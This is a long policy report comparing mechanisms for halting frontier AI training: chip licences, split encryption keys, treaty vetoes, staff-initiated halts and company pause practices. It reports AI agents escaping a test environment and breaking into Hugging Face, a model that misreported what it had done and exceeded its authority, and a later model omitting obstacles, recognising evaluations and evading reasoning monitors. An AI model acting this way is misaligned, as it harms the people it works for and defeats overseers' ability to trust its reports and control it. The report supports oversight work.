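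So in that option, what this report calls a strategic halt is part of the purpose. There is a case for it between hostile powers, where the alternative might be sabotage or a military strike. A joint laboratory differs because its members already share the technology and need to trust each other's safety warnings. If a member has withheld its signature to bargain for better terms, its partners will doubt it the next time it refuses to sign and cites a test result.

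Aarne and Petrie also describe a worse abuse, in which a state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to renew everyone else's licences and continue alone.

### Splitting the key to the model

A lock on the chips doesn't stop a government from copying the model and running it elsewhere. Forethought therefore proposes, "if technically feasible", encrypting the parameters and giving each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) would have to agree before anyone could use them.

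The mathematics is the easy part. A frontier model is an enormous file, so engineers would encrypt it and split the key, which is one long number. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. If any two of three people must agree to unlock the model, the engineers would draw a straight line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and give each person a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people could then draw the line through their points and read off the key. One person alone would learn nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

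For six of nine, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key. The first founder receives the value f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six of these values determine the whole curve, including s, while any five are compatible with every possible s. The real scheme uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, which prevents five founders from narrowing down the answer. The US would need five partners to unlock a model, and any four founders could keep it locked. Unlike with the kill switches, no single state could decide the outcome alone.

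Splitting the key has no effect on a run in progress, because the chips need the parameters in usable form throughout training. But if the laboratory encrypted its saved states in the same way, four founders could prevent it from resuming a paused run, even though the voting rules would let the US restart one by itself. The laboratory could not ask six governments for their shares several times a day, whenever a hardware fault interrupted the run. The chips would therefore have to hold a temporary key for routine restarts, and the staff would erase it when they called a safety halt. The founders would then want proof that nobody had kept a copy.

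The same problem arises when the founders unlock a finished model. Once six of them have combined their shares, whoever holds the decrypted file can copy it, and the split key no longer protects the model. Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting models so that only specified chips can decrypt them, inside the chips' enclosures. The split key therefore protects a model only if the hardware that uses the key is secure.

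### What remains unbuilt

Some of the lock's components exist. Chip makers sell processors that encrypt data while they work on it, and many devices accept only software signed by the manufacturer. The complete lock was still a plan in 2025, when *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* called research on licensing AI chips "currently nascent". Petrie and Aarne laid out a development programme costing between $10 million and $100 million.

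The enclosure is the most important missing part. Petrie and Aarne distinguish adversaries that tamper secretly from those that don't mind being seen. Visible damage deters only the first. To stop a state that would openly break in, the enclosure has to destroy the chip before the intruder reaches the processor or its keys. Their programme aims to build an enclosure that reveals tampering, so even if it succeeded, it wouldn't produce the lock that Forethought's founders would need against an American seizure.

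A licence that switches a chip on or off needs little more than a clock, a list of keys and a way to block the chip. To stop one training run without stopping other work, the processor must also identify what the chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne would prefer to do this by logging the mathematical operations and checking them automatically, but they say the method needs significant research before anyone can deploy it. The first licences would probably stop all work on a chip, as a kill switch does.

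Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the processor into all the leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, the world's frontier chips would not all have locks until sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. A joint laboratory would only have to equip its own machines, and could move sooner by adding a separate device to existing chips or changing their built-in software. Chip designers would have to help with the software change, and an attacker with physical access might get around it by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks a signature.

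The members would also have to trust whoever made the locks, which is difficult when the US is the state to be restrained and American companies design most of the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest open designs that every government can examine, or two guarantee processors from rival blocs that must agree before anything passes. They would also have inspectors take finished devices apart at random. If the inspectors sampled one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. That might deter a manufacturer from large-scale tampering, but a thief trying to extract one model may need only one compromised device.

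Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a treaty whose signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure as the more favourable scenario, but assumes in the analysis that they lack such keys. A great power's main reason to comply is then to avoid damaging its reputation.

### A veto that undoes a halt

A treaty can also give one state the final decision without any special hardware. The clearest example is a November 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the US and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades. It doesn't propose a joint laboratory,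 but it includes the parts that one would need: a council of states, a technical staff and a director.

Article III creates an Executive Council, initially of the US and China, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. The council makes its own decisions by consensus, and each member can veto any decision by the technical body. When delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can immediately change the size limits on training runs and chip clusters, and the boundaries of banned research. These changes last 30 days and then need the council's approval, which a single member can block.

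The authors say this lets the technical body move quickly, provided that its decisions can survive a veto. But a veto can also undo a halt. Suppose that a new training method makes small models much more capable, and on 1 March the Director-General lowers the maximum size of a run to a tenth of what it was. Runs above the new limit have to stop in both the US and China. On 31 March the council must confirm the change. The US can refuse on its own, and then the old limit returns and the runs may resume, however alarmed China is.

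Article IV, by contrast, gives each country a veto over some training runs. The treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the data centre. The article gives nobody the power to overrule a refusal, so an American run can't start if China withholds its approval.

| Decision in the draft agreement | What the US or China can do alone | Result |
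|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Withhold its inspectors' approval | The run doesn't start |
| Make an exception for a larger run | Veto the technical body's permission | The run stays banned |
| Pause a run that shows worrying abilities | Veto the technical body's order | The run continues |
| Keep an emergency limit beyond 30 days | Refuse to confirm it | The old limit returns |

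China can block an American run before it begins. Once the run has begun, the inspectors have no stated right to withdraw their approval, and the US can immediately veto a pause ordered by the technical body, with no 30-day wait. China would therefore have less power to stop a run after tests had revealed a danger than before training, when less is known about the model. A state that joined the council later could veto pauses and exceptions but could not block a run by withholding approval, because Article IV reserves the inspectors' approval for the US and China.

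The weakness does less damage in this treaty than it would in a laboratory, because the treaty starts from a ban. Developers had already trained several models above its limit of 10²⁴ operations by 2025, and one member can veto any attempt by the technical body to raise it. But a member can also undo a tightening, and the limit probably has to tighten over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for two years would allow models as capable as ones that today need nine times as much computation. Scher and colleagues hope to slow this progress by restricting research, but if some of that research continued anyway, any council member could prevent the limit from being lowered to match.

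In a joint laboratory the starting point would be a run in progress, so copying Article III would protect the run. If a safety board paused it, the government most eager for the model could cancel the pause the same day. The rules on the Director-General's tenure would be more worth copying. The council can recall the Director-General only by consensus, so a single offended government can't dismiss the official who ordered an emergency limit. That government could still refuse the official a second four-year term.

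### MAGIC, and who would hold its switch

The oldest of these plans is the least precise about who could call a halt. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single world laboratory for advanced AI, with a moratorium on such work everywhere else. They suggested putting it in a neutral, secure country like Singapore, which would avoid having a host state powerful enough to seize the project. They also wanted constant oversight and ways to abort training at signs of dangerous abilities, but didn't say who would give the order.

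A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), gives MAGIC an emergency "kill switch" but varies in its description of who would use it. In one passage "world leaders" can halt development or deployment. In another it is "regulators", and a caption refers to national and international ones. *Taking control* doesn't specify whether one leader could act alone or how many would have to agree, and it doesn't mention restarts. A switch that any one leader could use would work like Forethought's, while one that needed all of them to agree would let any government keep a dangerous run going.

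The switch may be an order to stop rather than a device. In an early stage, before MAGIC exists, one country would build the system for its own companies. A small government team would watch for danger and, if necessary, tell the developer or the owner of the chips to stop. This depends on the company obeying. Inside MAGIC, the official and the developer would belong to the same organisation, and the paper doesn't explain who would give the order if the laboratory's own management were the problem.

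Miotti and Wasil propose regular drills, a practical idea that the other plans lack. Every few months, the officials would actually halt a training run or withdraw a model for a few minutes and measure how long it took them to do so. A joint laboratory could lose almost no work by pausing just after the software has saved its state. It would find out whether the night shift recognised the order and whether the phone numbers still worked.

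Critics object to MAGIC's exemption from the compute limit, and their objection also affects the kill switch. Miotti and Wasil would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations for everyone except MAGIC. The case for a limit is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, which is as true of an international laboratory as of a company or an army. Critics of the exemption say that people can accept a universal ban, whereas an exception for the most responsible group invites every country to claim that it is responsible too. Scher and colleagues take a similar view of plans for a joint global project, arguing that no one, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They could, however, imagine a closely monitored global project once the danger has passed.

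Hausenloy and colleagues would answer that competition is a large part of the danger. A laboratory without rivals could start with models no more capable than existing ones, make them provably safe, and stop building if it failed. This reply is fair if haste is the main cause of risk, but weak if a careful team could also misread a model that nobody understands. In that case the exemption removes the one limit that doesn't depend on the team's judgement, and a halt would have to come from whoever held the switch.

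## Halting from the bottom up: staff, a duty officer and a safety board

Kill switches, split keys and treaty vetoes leave the halt to governments, which would usually hear of a danger after the staff did. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, would have the staff act first. She assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control, and takes no position on whether it should. Her design draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and describes the steps of a halt in far more detail than Forethought or the MAGIC papers do.

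### From the night shift to the board

Under the design, an engineer of any rank who notices a model in training trying to break out of its training environment can order a halt at once, at any hour. The order goes to a duty officer, a post senior staff would hold in rotation, and nobody else has to agree. The officer has no contact with the model while on duty. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that a model might become persuasive enough to talk its overseers out of stopping it, and an officer who isn't in contact with it is harder to win over. The officer can't check the engineer's claim either, but their job is only to carry out the order.

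The engineer might then have an hour to write a justification for two teams, one that checks whether the project follows its own safety rules and one that estimates its level of risk. If the teams find the threat credible, the case goes within several more hours to the safety board and a senior official in the executive branch. The longer the halt lasts, the more senior the person who has to approve it. If nobody below the board settles the matter, the board decides whether to resume training.

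Halting a run depends on somebody noticing the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, and also whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list or effective computation (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. In 2025 OpenAI's own policy set that factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. For urgent reports she points to CRITIC, the system that carries warnings of national security threats to the US president. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

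The president can also order a halt, because the reason to stop may come from outside, such as a rival state's alarm at American progress. The data centre would have no connection to outside networks, for security, so a remote switch could not reach it and even the president would have to go through the duty officer. Every halt therefore depends on one person answering the phone, and putting a second officer on call would cost little.

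### Easy to stop, hard to restart

| Step | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Stop a run | One technical worker, or the president |
| Keep it stopped for more than an hour | A senior member of staff |
| Keep it stopped for longer | More senior staff, then the board |
| Restart after the board has taken up the case | A supermajority of the board, after a safety case |
| Pass a hold point | A supermajority of the board, after a safety case |

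Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't fix the size of the board or of the supermajority. One of her models, the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities, has up to five members. On a board of five, a two-thirds majority would take four votes, so three members could not end a halt that a single engineer had begun.

The weak spot comes earlier, when a halt of more than an hour needs a senior signature. If nobody signs, the run presumably resumes, so a manager worried about the schedule could end the halt after an hour by finding the engineer's report unconvincing. But Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends requiring a safety case before training resumes, which, read literally, would send every false alarm to the board. A laboratory that adopted the design would have to choose between these rules, and it could let either of the two checking teams extend a halt until the board meets.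 She is also wary of hasty repairs at a low level, because training a model out of bad behaviour can teach it to deceive.

The hold points apply even if nobody raises an alarm. She suggests four: before pre-training, between pre-training and post-training, before internal use, and before the model receives wider access to systems, data or computing power. At each one the technical team presents a safety case, and work stops unless a supermajority of the board votes to continue. The third matters most for agents because it is the first after post-training. None of the four covers release to outside users, so a joint laboratory that planned to publish its models would need a fifth.

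Safety cases come from industries that know their hazards well. American reactor designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She still wants the project to keep strictly to the standard, so she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. But a government that founded the project to overtake China might be unwilling to wait at the third hold point for a scientific breakthrough, which is why she wants an act of Congress to make the board's decisions binding.

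### How workers use the right to stop

The best-known precedent Hastings-Woodhouse cites is the cord above Toyota's assembly lines, which she describes as triggering an automatic stop. In practice, the line usually keeps moving. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) explains that when a worker pulls the cord, a yellow lamp lights and a team leader is called, who has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the line reaches the end of a work cycle. If they fix the problem in time, a second pull cancels the stop. Otherwise one segment of the line stops, while small stocks of part-built cars keep the next segment busy for a few minutes.

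The end of a work cycle roughly corresponds to the moment in a training run when the software has just saved its state. If a danger can wait a few minutes, the duty officer could let the run reach that point and meanwhile call someone who knows the model. If the model is trying to escape, the chips have to stop immediately. The duty officer should be able to order either kind of halt.

Schifferes (2007) reported in *The triumph of lean production* that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice. He blamed the difference on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The figures come from a single news report and the plants built different vehicles, but a difference in the number of problems could hardly explain a thousandfold gap.

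Ford had also tried to copy more than the cord. Jeffrey Liker, who writes about Toyota's methods, told Lean Blog that Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years and created team leaders to answer the calls. Ford's finance department then announced that it would compare the plant with one that had no such leaders, and that the job might be cut if it didn't prove its value. Liker thinks the approach would have worked given time, though he can't prove it. An AI laboratory could also be tempted to cut such jobs, because the staff who respond to alarms look idle on most nights.

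Many dangerous industries give every worker the authority to stop unsafe work. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, both did so on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, or CSB (2016), most frontline workers felt they understood the hazards, but their supervisors had doubts. "They don't know what they don't know," one person said. PBS recounted that an official report also cited "overall complacency" that may have kept the crew from recognising the crisis or shutting down operations. Fear may also have played a part, since many workers had said in a confidential survey weeks before the explosion that they expected reprisals for reporting mistakes, according to SEJ's *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*, a summary of New York Times reporting.

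An AI laboratory could easily repeat the first of these failures. An engineer who watches hardware alarms and error curves may not know that the model has learned to plan a cyberattack. Staff can make little use of the right to halt a run if they cannot see the test results.

Surveys suggest that workers often do not use their authority to stop work even when they see a danger. In a study mainly of the oil and gas industry, published in the trade magazine Drilling Contractor (2011), employees noticed about three unsafe acts a week and stepped in on 1.2 of them, or 39 per cent. Drilling Contractor (2014) reported that 97 per cent of those surveyed said they had that authority. The training firm behind the study, the RAD Group (2011), surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries and found that about a fifth of the interventions failed, so witnesses stopped fewer than a third of the unsafe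 acts they saw. The main reasons people gave for staying silent were that the other person would get angry and that speaking up would make no difference.

The firm sells the training in speaking up that it recommends, and it relied on workers' accounts of their own behavior. Still, most of these acts were probably small ones by a colleague and easy to correct. An engineer who has to stop a billion-dollar run may hesitate longer.

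Hastings-Woodhouse also cites cockpit training, known as crew resource management, which followed several fatal accidents in the 1970s and taught junior crew members to challenge captains. She says it revolutionised aviation safety protocols, but the evidence on results is weaker. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, cite research in which such training made people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises, and reviews that found no improvement in safety from the programmes as a whole. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, found that stopping depends on circumstances as well as individual willingness. In their focus groups, job security and support from managers made a difference, and a written policy gave people something to cite.

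Havinga and colleagues then had one of their team ride along with a water company's repair crews over three months. The crews frequently stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew. They saw this as finding the best way to get the job done, not as a safety decision. Safety procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but seldom made them stop, because the next crew would have had to follow the same rules at the same site.

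The comparison is imperfect because a training run has no second crew. But a laboratory could give its engineers another option for a doubtful run, such as pausing it to test a copy of the latest saved state while the chips work on another experiment. Pausing for a test could then become as ordinary as pausing for a hardware fault.

Some disagreements are less urgent, as when an engineer thinks the board was wrong to restart a run. For these, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure, which lets employees file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the opinion, and the employee can appeal. She would add a surrogate to speak for the dissenter, who could then stay anonymous. She notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people at government agencies from using such channels,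 and that retaliation has occasionally occurred even where the agency forbids it.

### Sabotage under cover of safety

Hastings-Woodhouse raises the objection that an insider could delay the project on purpose and call it a safety concern. One of her replies is that a junior worker's halt lapses after an hour unless someone senior signs. At $10 million a day, an hour costs about $420,000. Somebody who halted a 100-day run for an hour every day would waste about four days of computing, worth $42 million, but would have to submit a hundred written justifications, and colleagues would notice. A group would be harder to deal with, because 24 people taking turns could stop the run for a whole day, and she sets no limit on repeated halts. The laboratory could require a senior signature for any second halt based on the same evidence.

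Under Hastings-Woodhouse's alternative, staff would ask the compliance or risk team for a halt, and the team would have to answer within a short period. A saboteur could then do very little alone, but halts in response to genuine warnings would also be delayed. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how quickly people could lose control of a model. She mentions the possibility, which she calls speculative but not thoroughly rebutted, that an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. Since the project may be unable to rule this out beforehand, she concludes that the most risk-averse policy is to let all staff halt a run immediately.

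Experience in car plants and on oil rigs supports her, because workers there seem far more likely to stay silent than to stop the work too often. But those workers had little reason to want their employer to fail, and some of the staff in a laboratory shared by several states might have one.

### With several governments instead of one

In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, the president nominates the board's members and the Senate confirms them, as they do for the American nuclear boards. A joint laboratory has no Senate, so it would need another way to appoint its board. If the council chose the board by simple majority under Forethought's voting rules, the US could fill every seat. If each of the nine founders named one member, no state would control the board, but its members might behave like delegates. If a restart then required a two-thirds vote, any four members could prevent it.

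The nuclear weapons safety board offers a better starting point. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same political party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of people qualified to serve. A treaty could limit each state to one seat and let the scientific academies of the member countries draw up the list. It could also allow dismissal only by consensus, as Scher and colleagues do for their Director-General, so that a board member would not lose the seat for blocking a popular model.

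The members would still argue about who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. Those who knew the concepts rated the risks differently, so the qualifications required would partly determine how often the board refused. A government that wanted training to proceed quickly could make refusals much less likely by insisting on eminent professors of machine learning. The independent research groups she lists as sources of expertise are American, so smaller members might have to nominate foreigners.

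The board would also need a legal basis that the council could not easily take away. EFAI's assembly, for instance, might be able to overrule a safety board it had set up itself. The founders could write the board's powers into the statutes and require a large majority to change them.

The hold points would be the easiest place for a strategic halt. No team can yet write a complete safety case for a very advanced model, so a board member acting for a rival government could always find a real gap and vote no in apparent good faith. On a board of five, two such members would be enough. The members could make this harder by agreeing in advance what evidence each hold point needs, and by requiring anyone who votes no to state in writing which step of the argument fails. The team could then repair that step and return to the board. A determined member could move on to the next gap, but the pattern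 of objections would be on record.

Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board the same access to data centres, information and personnel that on-site contractors have. In a joint laboratory, members would then have to show a rival's nominee how the model works. If they refuse, the board will have to vote based on summaries prepared by the people who want to continue the run.

Governments often second staff to joint projects, so that they work at the laboratory while keeping a post at home. A seconded engineer might halt a run, or keep quiet about a bad result, because a ministry asked for it. The charter could forbid staff to take instructions from any government, as the UN Charter does for UN staff, but nobody could enforce that rule on private calls home. The laboratory could also allow seconded staff to request halts but not order them. That would reduce the risk of sabotage, but it would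 take power from some of the most independent staff, whose careers don't depend on the director.

If the laboratory employed its staff directly, their ties to governments would be looser. Under Forethought's plan the engineers would work for a contractor, and contractors can be left out of safety consultation. On the Deepwater Horizon, 118 of the 126 people aboard were contractors, and CSB criticised the later American offshore rules for requiring operators to consult only their own employees on safety. The same rules give all personnel the authority to stop dangerous work, but CSB found that workers who use it are not protected well enough against reprisal. The rules also make stopping a responsibility, so a worker who fails to stop the work could be blamed for an accident. In the UK, Norway and Australia, both contractors and employees elect safety representatives, and British representatives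 can go to the regulator if managers ignore a hazard. A joint laboratory could let elected representatives take a colleague's warning to the board without naming the colleague. The right to halt should cover everyone on site, and the treaty should specify how people who use it are protected, because staff from nine countries could otherwise spend months arguing about whose employment law applies.

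If one duty officer served at a time, a government that opposed a halt would know which nights its own citizen was on duty. Having two officers from different states on duty together would remove most of that advantage, if either could stop the run but restarting it required both.

A joint laboratory has no equivalent of the president. The director could order a halt from above but would be unlikely to know about a diplomatic crisis. If every head of government could give the order, each could veto the work alone, with the same leverage as Forethought's kill switches. The staged halt is a compromise. One government could stop the run for 24 hours through the duty officers, a week's halt would need the support of two more governments, and after that the council would decide. If a halt cost $10 million a day, a lone government could annoy its partners but would gain little to bargain with.

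Restarting after such a halt would be harder. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to questions of technical safety, and a safety case cannot show that a diplomatic crisis is over. The council would have to decide, and under Forethought's voting rules the US could lift the halt as soon as the council took it up. A government that had stopped the run because of a threat to its own territory would still want a say after that point.

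## Who stops a run at today's companies

Hastings-Woodhouse's safety board and duty officers exist only as a design, but the companies that build frontier models already halt some of their work. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest run. Six weeks later it cancelled the release of a finished model. A company can halt work more easily than a joint laboratory can, because one management controls the chips, employs the staff and is responsible for the cost. Even so, it is often hard to tell who inside the company made the decision.

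### Who decides on paper

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in fields such as biological weapons and hacking. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

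A model that reaches OpenAI's High level must have adequate safeguards before release, but training may continue without them. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. Only the Critical level therefore requires the company to pause training until safeguards are in place.

The board committee also has some power of its own. *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (Peters, The Verge, 2024) reported that it could delay launches over safety concerns. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could even halt a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. Both statements concern releases. If the leadership insisted on continuing a training run that worried the board, the directors' surest remedy would be to replace the chief executive.

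OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 over a different complaint, that he had not been candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days to a mostly new board.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a named officer a share in the decision. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy. Before going ahead with a model, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, but they did not need approval from either. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on risk reports and provides for outside reviewers to examine them.

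At Google DeepMind, internal committees share the decision. Under the 2025 edition of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a response plan when tests suggest a model is close to a dangerous level of ability. Bodies such as its AGI Safety Council then approve the plan, which may pause deployment or further development.

### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop and then withdrew it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic revised the policy in later versions, then replaced it on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes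 the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

TIME also reported that, under what remained of the promise, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The same leaders would bear the losses from a delay.

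There is a serious argument for the change. If a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the rivals will build the dangerous models anyway, with fewer precautions, and the careful developer will lose its influence over the field. But a promise to pause is most useful when keeping it is inconvenient, and a company's model does not become safer because a competitor has a better one. When several companies are close together, each can honestly say that it isn't clearly in the lead, so such a rule requires none of them to stop.

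OpenAI and Google DeepMind also kept some discretion. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival. In 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it would put work on hold, or add further protocols, if a model became too capable for its safeguards. By 2025, it wrote only that a response plan may include a hold.

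Semafor adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without action from regulators. OpenAI's conduct that summer suggests that a company can slow down alone for weeks, but it is not evidence that one could do so for months.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents were seeking information for a task.

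*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of what followed. The company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

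On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run started again on 28 August, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. OpenAI had called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether training was under way when the hold began.

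Neither account names the person or committee who made these decisions. OpenAI raised its security and alignment requirements and then judged for itself that it had met them. What triggered the pause is also a little unclear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause followed the incident and was used to harden its training systems. The break-in seems to have contributed at least as much to the pause as the thresholds in the framework.

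At OpenAI, automatic detectors now monitor a model's internal activity during training and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

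OpenAI's rule reverses the default in Hastings-Woodhouse's design. In her design, an engineer stops the run at once, and the halt lapses after an hour unless somebody senior supports it. At OpenAI, the run continues while staff investigate and stops if they remain unsure. This wastes less computing on false alarms, but a model that is breaking into something could continue for up to an hour. A manager who wants to keep the run going has to prove that the alarm is false, which is harder than withholding support for a halt under Hastings-Woodhouse's design. OpenAI's account does not cover who may restart the run after a pause.

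OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between tasks. Before the summer, the company concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which models used tools.

OpenAI has since moved toward a formal hold point in training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal, since each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In November OpenAI added Control Room, which its *Safety* news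 page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

OpenAI also wants its rivals to accept similar limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposes that all developers show adequate safeguards before crossing agreed thresholds. The proposal does not settle the first threshold or how to pass the check. OpenAI has also said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

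### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier in September, with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch the new model within days or weeks but cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

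Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at staying within its authority. She said it did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the reports gave no new release date.

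The decision came after training and before release, the last point at which a developer can stop a model without withdrawing it from users. Staff raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome in public, but the reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole. Under the Preparedness Framework, the leadership would have made it on the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

The tests at issue also measured how the model behaved, whereas High and Critical are levels of ability. OpenAI had written on 1 September that a model as good at hacking as Astra needs a very high standard of alignment, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. This is probably the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet.

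The predecessor had set a high standard. In an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face case, a model could attack surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Comparing each model with the last one gives a company a simple standard it can apply quickly. But the standard is only as good as the model already on sale, and small declines within the margin of error can add up.

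OpenAI lost less by shelving the model than it would have by stopping a training run partway through. Its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and it kept developing the next version. Zeff reported that the company would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A similar fault was among those that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions.

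The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoting the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), noted that the new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The November results are therefore weaker evidence than the same scores from a model that couldn't recognise a test.

OpenAI seems to have made its checks stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, describes safeguards at each stage, with isolated environments during research and alignment tests for internal use. The company says its requirements are slowing releases.

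### A safety board with two owners

OpenAI also shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, with members from both companies. It is the closest thing yet to a joint laboratory's safety board. In 2023, OpenAI said the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of ability. Its authority apparently did not extend to training.

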